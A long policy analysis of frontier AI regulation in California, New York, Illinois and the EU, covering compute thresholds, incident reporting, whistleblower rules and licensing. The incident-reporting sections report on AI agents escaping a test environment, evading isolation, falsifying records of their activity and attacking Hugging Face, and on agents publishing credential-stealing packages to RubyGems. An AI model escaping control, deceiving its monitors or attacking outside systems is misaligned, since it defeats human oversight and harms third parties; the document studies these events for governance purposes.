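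Outside ratings also suggest that the standards companies write for themselves are often weak. SaferAI, a non-profit cited by CSIS, scored companies' published frameworks and gave the best one 34% for the maturity of its risk management. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Both groups want companies to do much more, so they may grade harshly, but a top score of 34% is low even allowing for that.

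Defenders of disclosure can reply that these ratings were possible only because the companies had published something to rate. Once frameworks are public, researchers can see which company has the vaguest thresholds, and legislators can turn the better practices into requirements. SB 53 has some provisions that support this. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, and the attorney general a yearly summary of whistleblower reports. Starting in 2028, New York's office must publish yearly reports that also recommend changes to the state's law.

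The reply is plausible but untested. Illinois went beyond SB 53 and required audits before California had published any of its yearly summaries, so evidence from disclosure can't have contributed much to that decision. Some of the most useful evidence, on models that companies use only internally, goes to officials in confidence. The "verify" half of the approach also needs work, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Members of their writing group have since moved to Anthropic and to the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of their advisers has moved to OpenAI. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but some supporters of starting with disclosure now work for companies whose disclosures the approach relies on.

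Another risk is that lawmakers will go no further than the first step. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states' bills moved quickly towards its final, less controversial text. Illinois is the main exception so far.

### Which models and which companies

The state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. With a computing threshold, a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and an outsider can make a rough estimate afterwards. But such a threshold is less good at identifying dangerous models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered.

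DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made this concern more concrete because it performed well at a reported cost of only $6 million. Michigan's bill would address this by covering any model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. An earlier version of New York's bill covered cheap models trained by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. New York dropped that clause, which developers could have avoided by using another technique.

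The EU is more flexible because its AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. A draft of SB 53 had a weaker provision, under which the attorney general would have reported dangerous smaller developers to the legislature and waited for it to pass a new law. The final act omits even this, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. Designation catches more of the dangerous models, but a company can't be certain in advance whether the rules will apply to it.

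The revenue test raises a separate problem, because a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it earns much. Most people would probably consider it fair to spare a start-up with ten employees the heavier duties, but the test also spares this laboratory. Until its revenue passes $500 million, it doesn't need a safety framework. It only has to provide the basic transparency report and incident reports, give whistleblowers some protections, and be honest about catastrophic risk.

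The number of models the rules cover depends heavily on the threshold. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's strictest tier covers about eighteen models, six times as many as the state laws do. Both counts are probably too low, because developers often keep their training computation secret and Epoch can't estimate it for every model.

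### Which risks and how much harm

American legislators agree on a short list of dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added a model's escape from its developer's or user's control, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts did the same later. The EU's code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

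The definitions of catastrophe differ in a similar way. The state laws set a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident has no such minimum, and it includes a single death, serious harm to the environment and violations of fundamental rights. If criminals used a model to steal a million people's medical records, causing $200 million in damage and no deaths, the theft would fall far short of the state laws' minimum, but it could well count as a serious incident in the EU because it violated privacy.

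A law is easier to agree on when it defines the harms it covers narrowly. Hardly anyone defends a right to build models that help with nerve agents, whereas including "manipulation" would lead to arguments about political speech. But the narrow definition also limits the agreement on frontier AI laws in the US to a small part of what people worry about.

### A model that the EU covers and the states do not

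Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than three times the EU's upper threshold. If the company offers the model in Europe, it must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. In the US, the same model is at 36% of the threshold in the three state laws, so it isn't a frontier model under any of them. Unless the company has also trained a model above that threshold, it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

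The company's duties can change after the first training run, because the state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. If the company used more than another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the original amount, its total would exceed the threshold of 10^26 and it would become a large frontier developer. It would then have to publish a framework, and a transparency report if it released the improved version. A company could avoid these duties by stopping training just short of the threshold, though one competing to have the best model probably wouldn't.

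### One national rule or a federal floor

The federal government could make the differences between the states irrelevant by preempting their laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the three frontier laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt existing and future state laws.

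The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026, called the Great American AI Act, is narrower than the moratorium. For three years, states could not pass or enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but they could still enforce general laws and rules on how people offer or use AI products. In exchange, the draft would make much of the states' template federal law, including frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and would add audits by licensed firms. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so a framework that was 30 days late could cost $30 million.

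The draft doesn't draw a clear line between development and use. The Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to be the laws most affected, but notes that many other state laws mix the two. A law on chatbots, for instance, might require a company to change how it trains them. Even SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, so lawyers could argue that this requirement survives.

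The case for one national rule is that a company trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a separate version for each state. The strictest state therefore effectively sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Each new state law also adds another agency with its own forms and deadlines. And the federal government is better placed to judge catastrophic risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, because they are matters of national security.

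The complaint that state laws form a patchwork applies less to frontier laws than to AI laws in general. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because their core duties are similar. The remaining differences in audits, agencies and whistleblower rules are inconvenient but manageable for companies worth many billions of dollars. Michigan's different threshold shows how the burden could grow.

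Under a federal floor, by contrast, Congress would set minimum duties and states could add to them. States have acted while Congress has not, and if the 2025 moratorium had become law, Illinois probably could not have introduced audits in 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar, the Springfield Business Journal reported. A floor also protects against a weak federal law, or one that a later administration declines to enforce. The drawback is that companies would still have to comply with the strictest state's rules.

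The state laws leave room for a federal rule. In California and New York, a company can meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Illinois extends this option to its whole act, but only if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could override that minimum. The June draft might eventually make its federal duties a minimum too, since states could add to any that outlasted the three-year freeze.

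Congress had not settled the matter by the November 2026 elections. In September, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported the following week, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Congress had essentially no time left to act before the elections.

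Democrats then won both chambers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, predicts a sharp rise in federal and state AI legislation. But President Trump can still veto federal bills, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this makes light regulation the realistic outcome. Londono works for the libertarian Cato Institute, which would welcome that outcome, but the seat counts support the point about the veto. WilmerHale gives Democrats 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, though these figures are approximate because the count is incomplete and dated before the election. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

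Democrats and the administration could strike a deal in which Democrats get binding federal duties and the administration gets preemption of state laws, which is roughly what the June draft offers. But Democrats who now control the agenda may see less reason to give up state laws that their own party's governors signed. If there is no deal, New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois framework and audit duties begin a year later.

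## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

A safety framework describes how a developer intends to prevent disasters, but officials also need incident reports to learn when something has gone wrong. In the 2023 survey, experts supported incident reporting almost as strongly as audits, and all three state laws include it. But those laws define an incident so narrowly that they might not cover one of the most prominent AI accidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

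Incident reporting differs from three other ways of sharing information about AI failures. Public incident databases collect accounts of harm for anyone to read. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw, ideally before anyone exploits it. Routine risk reports, such as the quarterly summaries of internal use that large developers send to the states, are due whether or not an incident has occurred.

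The glossary of the EU's Code of Practice (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, a model might try to copy its weights to an outside server and fail only because the connection happened to be down. Nobody is harmed, but the company learns that its safeguards didn't work.

### From the event to the report

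California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of "critical safety incident", as the statutes published by AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly show:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
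4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The fourth category is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Under SB 53, loss of model control is reportable only if someone is hurt, and a cyberattack is generally reportable only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale, although a California State Senate press release gave loss of model control and major cyberattacks as examples of what the law makes reportable.

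States differ on how much a developer must know before the reporting deadline starts to run. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but the law doesn't define "discover". In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred or from a reasonable belief that one has, but doesn't specify which applies if the dates differ.

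Suppose monitoring software raises an alarm on day 1, engineers have good reason by day 3 to believe that a model has deceived them in a dangerous way, and an investigation confirms it on day 20. The Illinois report is due on day 6. New York's is also due on day 6, or on day 23 if the company can count from its own determination. California's is due on day 18 or day 35, depending on whether a company "discovers" an incident when it has good reason to believe it happened or when it confirms it. California's vague wording could delay a report by 17 days, more than the 12-day difference between its deadline and the other states'.

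| | Clock starts when the developer... | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | optional |
| New York (RAISE Act) | determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | new office in the Department of Financial Services | optional |
| Illinois (SB 315) | reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 72 hours | emergency management agency and attorney general | optional |
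| EU Code of Practice | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | at least every four weeks, then a final report |

The enacted text of SB 315 sets a deadline of 72 hours, though some summaries give California's 15 days. All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines give developers twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an attack or a failing power grid can do more damage while officials wait.

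The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, including federal agencies, but the public gets only anonymised yearly totals. Illinois also meant to keep employees' reports confidential, but its exemption covers reports under Section 30 of the act, which does not concern employees. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20, so this is probably a drafting mistake.

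The initial American report is short, and the developer decides whether to add to it. New York's office could ask for more, because it can make rules on "post-critical safety incident information" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). Companies that sign the European code must analyse the root cause and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025).

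The American laws also have an enforcement gap. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue has the same duty as OpenAI but faces no fine under these laws for ignoring it.

### Why incident reporting is popular

The most obvious reason incident reporting has broad support is that it costs companies little. An Illinois report needs a date, an explanation of why the event qualifies and a short description, which a lawyer could write in an afternoon. The cost is low partly because none of the state laws requires a company to look for incidents, so one that monitors its models less will have less to report. The European code costs more to follow because signatories must also check sources such as police reports, news stories and social media for incidents involving their models.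 Legislators can make reporting more useful by requiring more of companies, but they would probably lose some of the support that depends on its low cost.

Supporters can also point to aviation, healthcare and finance, which Kolt and colleagues cite as industries where reporting has long been normal and helps firms learn from one another's failures. These precedents are encouraging, but they depend on details that the AI laws mostly lack, such as aviation's protection from sanctions for people who report.

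Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. British rules give organisations 72 hours to report a breach to their regulator, which only then informs the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that helps with the response. The UK government's *Incident reporting* concludes that this delays help and that regulators don't hear about a range of incidents. It also criticises the lack of a duty to warn affected customers. The American AI laws have a similar weakness, because they don't provide for warning other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

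The third reason is that people can support reporting without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is slight will expect few reports and little expense, while someone who is very worried will expect early warnings. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a whole on similar grounds, as a way to gather evidence while the risk is uncertain.

I find this the strongest of the reasons in principle, but the disagreement returns once someone has to define an incident.

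The law initially leaves it to the company to judge whether a model's deception has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe, and a company that considers catastrophe very unlikely will rarely conclude that it has.

### The Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model acting through software tools) were involved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents got around measures that isolated them from the internet and from each other, and some falsified records of their own activity. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly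 and told the EU's AI Office.

Only California's law was in force at the time. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Nothing indicates that anyone was hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion, which rules out SB 53's first three incident categories.

The fourth category might apply, because falsifying records is a way of deceiving the developer's monitors. The exclusion for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, since the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A reasonable lawyer could argue that an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company met that standard, while another could reply that the damage was limited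 and that the models had reduced safeguards because they were being tested.

It is also unclear whether the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage counts as a frontier model, because public information doesn't show whether its training exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did, and if the deception was serious enough, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report the incident. If the same incident had happened in 2027, the same questions would have determined whether OpenAI had to report it in New York and Illinois, where the deadline would have been 72 hours.

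Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face incident, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Act's drafters wrote the definition for AI products with specific uses and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

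The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice does the same. Both mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so a model can apparently be the attacker as well as the target. On this reading, OpenAI, which signed the code, had five days to report after it became aware of its models' involvement. The institute supports this reading because the duty is meant to tell regulators about emerging dangers, and EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

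The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI did not intend to release its internal model. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

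The RubyGems incident of May 2026 shows what can happen when the duty to report is uncertain. OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. California's law very probably didn't require a report, since there were no known injuries and no known deception of OpenAI itself. Whether European law required one depends on whether this was a "serious" breach and whether the models involved were covered. OpenAI may have concluded in good faith that it had no duty to report, but European officials still didn't get a report that might have been useful two months before the Hugging Face attack.

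### What should count as an incident

Under an executive order, California agencies must recommend changes to the state's definition so that it covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI wants the state to require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. The institute also wants developers to report theft of unreleased weights, and near misses that they consider important to public safety.

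The best argument for including near misses is that they should be more common than catastrophes, and so give officials more evidence about the risk. Suppose pessimists expect an AI catastrophe with a probability of 2% a year, and optimists put it at 0.02%. If companies report only catastrophes, a year without reports has a probability of 98% on the first view and 99.98% on the second, so officials learn almost nothing from it about who is right. Suppose also that the pessimists expect three serious near misses a year and the optimists expect 0.3. If near misses occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of a year with none is e^−3, or 5%, for the pessimists and e^−0.3, or 74%, for the optimists. Such a year would be about fifteen times as likely if the optimists were right. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that companies detect and report every near miss,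 but near-miss reports would still be more informative even with a fair amount of under-reporting.

The main objection is that officials could receive more reports than they can read. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 gets around some minor control, a strict rule would produce ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. A small state office would struggle to find the important ones. The European code partly solves this by letting companies combine similar incidents in one report. Legislators could also ask for immediate reports of attacks on outsiders and monthly totals for everything else.

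Deception is difficult to define for a different reason. The states were right to exclude deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it, because otherwise a company that tested its models more thoroughly would have more incidents to report. But the exclusion could become a loophole if companies describe their tests broadly enough. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is a bigger problem, because there is no agreed way to measure it. The institute prefers observable events, such as a model disabling a monitor, because a company can tell whether they have happened.

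American state laws cover models that only the company's own staff use, but in most cases they require a report only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The European rules apply to much smaller harms, though they may not cover a model that never reaches the market. The institute recommends that California attach the reporting duty to the developer, so that it covers incidents involving any of the developer's foundation models, including those still in training and those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

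Fear of liability gives companies a reason to interpret any definition narrowly. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, but a report could still help someone who sues under existing law. New York lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, regard this as a way to soften the threat of liability. Under the European code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The institute suggests going further and shielding companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation does. That would encourage honesty, but a careless company shouldn't be able to escape all consequences by reporting promptly. A reasonable compromise would be to waive regulatory fines while leaving victims free to sue.

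Even a well-drafted definition is of limited use if officials can't investigate. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The institute proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and warn other developers confidentially. These powers would make reporting considerably more valuable, but also much more burdensome than the duty companies have been willing to accept.

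### Whistleblower protection

When a company doesn't report an incident, its employees may be the only people who know about it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who discloses certain dangers or violations. A safety researcher would qualify, but an accountant who found evidence of a cover-up probably wouldn't, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

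The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The danger can come from any foundation model, including one too small to count as a frontier model, so employees can disclose some dangers that the company has no duty to report. But if the definition of an incident doesn't cover an event like the one at RubyGems, the company doesn't violate the act by failing to report it, and the employee would have to show a danger of catastrophe instead.

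SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower every month on any investigation, and share the disclosures every quarter with all directors except any the whistleblower has accused.

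The remedies are fairly strong. If a company dismisses a safety researcher three weeks after she contacts the attorney general, she has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and, if she wins, make the company pay her legal fees.

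Illinois copied California's prohibitions without these remedies, although DLA Piper describes it as adopting California's whistleblower protections. Its act has no rule on the burden of proof or legal fees, doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, and gives individuals no right to sue. An employee in Illinois would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. Illinois improved on California in one respect, by also protecting reports made to its emergency management agency. The European code is weaker still, since it mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

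Whistleblower protection is widely accepted partly because it places little burden on a company unless it retaliates. It also extends familiar employment law and needs no new inspectors. Restricting protected disclosures to officials and people inside the company reduces the risk of leaking trade secrets to competitors. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 69% of respondents supported a federal whistleblower bill, with almost no difference between the parties. Among the nine frameworks CSIS compared, only the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments lack such protection.

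New York's omission is hard to explain, because Governor Hochul's opening proposal was almost identical to SB 53, as Route Fifty reported. The amendment that became law contains no section on employees and no reason for leaving one out. Its drafters may have left out the whistleblower rules because SB 53 puts them in California's labor code, separate from the duties for developers in the business code, which New York's amendment follows closely. Legislators may also have considered New York's general whistleblower law sufficient. Industry pressure is another possibility, though companies had already accepted the same protection in California.

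## Licensing and the power to block a release

A developer that publishes its framework, reports its incidents and doesn't retaliate against whistleblowers can still release any model it likes. Licensing would require it to get government permission first, which is largely why licensing is the most contested of the five instruments. No American law licenses frontier models. Yet in June 2026 the Trump administration, whose policy rules out licensing, held back the best models of two leading developers within two weeks of each other.

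### What counts as a licence

A licence is permission given in advance, so the easiest way to recognise a licensing rule is to ask what happens if the authority never acts on a developer's paperwork. If the law requires only notification, the developer can release its model anyway, but if it requires a licence, the developer has to wait.

| Rule | If the authority does nothing | If the authority objects |
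|---|---|---|
| Registration or notification | developer may release | developer may still release |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | developer waits for the test or a deadline | developer may still release |
| Blocking power | developer may release | developer must hold the model back |
| Emergency stop order | developer may keep running the model | developer must restrict it or shut it down |
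| Licensing | developer may not release | developer may not release |
| Ban | developer may not release | nobody can grant permission |

Officials can keep a model off the market with either a blocking power or a licensing requirement, but the two differ in who has to act. To block a release, officials have to notice the problem, collect evidence and defend their decision, possibly in court. Under a licensing requirement, the developer has to satisfy the officials, so any doubt counts against release.

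Emergency stop orders mostly concern models that are already running. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, but they wouldn't need permission to launch them.

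Licences also differ in what they cover. A government could license a company, a training run, a release or, as export licences do, access by particular customers.

### A compulsory test with a deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, stops just short of licensing. Before public release, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

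This is mandatory testing without a veto. The developer has to wait, but only for a limited time, and nobody can refuse. Changing either of two features would produce a different rule:

| | Deadline passes: developer may release | No deadline: developer must wait |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's findings are advice | OpenAI's proposal | a delay that CAISI could prolong forever |
| CAISI's findings are binding | a blocking power that expires | a licence |

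OpenAI wanted the deadline because an agency with no formal power to refuse could still block a model's release by never finishing its tests (top right-hand cell).

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the proposal's deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. Suppose five developers each have a new model ready every two months, and CAISI can finish two evaluations a month. On average, 2.5 models would arrive each month, so one in five would reach the market without a completed evaluation. If the same staff ran a licensing system, every model would be evaluated before release, but the queue would grow by half a model a month. After a year, six models would be waiting, which is three months' work.

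CAISI completes roughly two evaluations a month. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 assessments. Some of those assessments were probably much quicker than a full pre-release evaluation. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the underlying model's capabilities (NIST, 2026).

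Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as the extensions eventually run out. Otherwise the proposal would in effect become a licensing system.

### From OpenAI's licensing proposal to SB 1047

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out smaller competitors. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing body that September. But in May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

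Legislators have made similar proposals. In December 2024, two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Hawley and Blumenthal's next bill, in 2025, would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale.

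California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have required a licence either. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under its control. This limit to copies under its control mattered for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The bill would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would have been the first to judge whether it did.

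Neither provision appears in the state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act included a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases, but the amended law dropped it. After SB 1047 failed, sponsors had good reason to avoid anything that looked like control over releases.

The shutdown idea returned in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, and that Republican Senator John Kennedy was preparing a similar bill in September. The House bill goes further than SB 1047 in that federal officials could order the developer to act.

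### The restrictions of June 2026

Under the voluntary process in President Trump's executive order of June 2, a developer can ask whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark. Tillipman reports that the access period in an earlier draft was 90 days, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected. They worried, among other things, that voluntary review would become licensing. The final order therefore states that nothing in the section on this process authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

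Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. But Anthropic could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

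The order's legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the department relied partly on its power to stop technology from reaching foreign military intelligence services. The department had never treated a model as a controlled technology separately from its weights or code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the order, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was legal.

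Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI's own tests had found that the flagship model, Sol, could spot the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but could not produce a working one, which put it below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

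After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

The Anthropic order was plainly licensing for foreign users, because it forbade access without a licence. Its effect on Americans came from a technical problem. The OpenAI case was legally a request, and OpenAI called its decision voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, which would make such a request hard to refuse. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the two actions together as "de facto" licensing. The Center for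 American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly argues that government approval of releases has become an established practice.

Some critics object less to government control than to the lack of rules. In Roytburg and Nolan's article, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained of an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or public transparency. In an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what they have to prove and can appeal a refusal. Neither was true here, and Forlini (2026) reported in August that the administration had no plans to publish its testing framework.

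Companies that want federal contracts may also find it hard to stay out of a voluntary process. Tillipman notes that agencies could favour bidders whose models have been through the government's evaluation, and later require the evaluation for all bidders. Contractors could then demand the same from their suppliers. A developer that refused to participate could lose a very large customer, even if no licence were required.

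### The argument for licensing

The case for licensing depends on three claims: that releasing a dangerous model can do irreversible harm, that testers can detect the danger beforehand, and that an authority can judge the evidence well enough for its refusals to do more good than harm.

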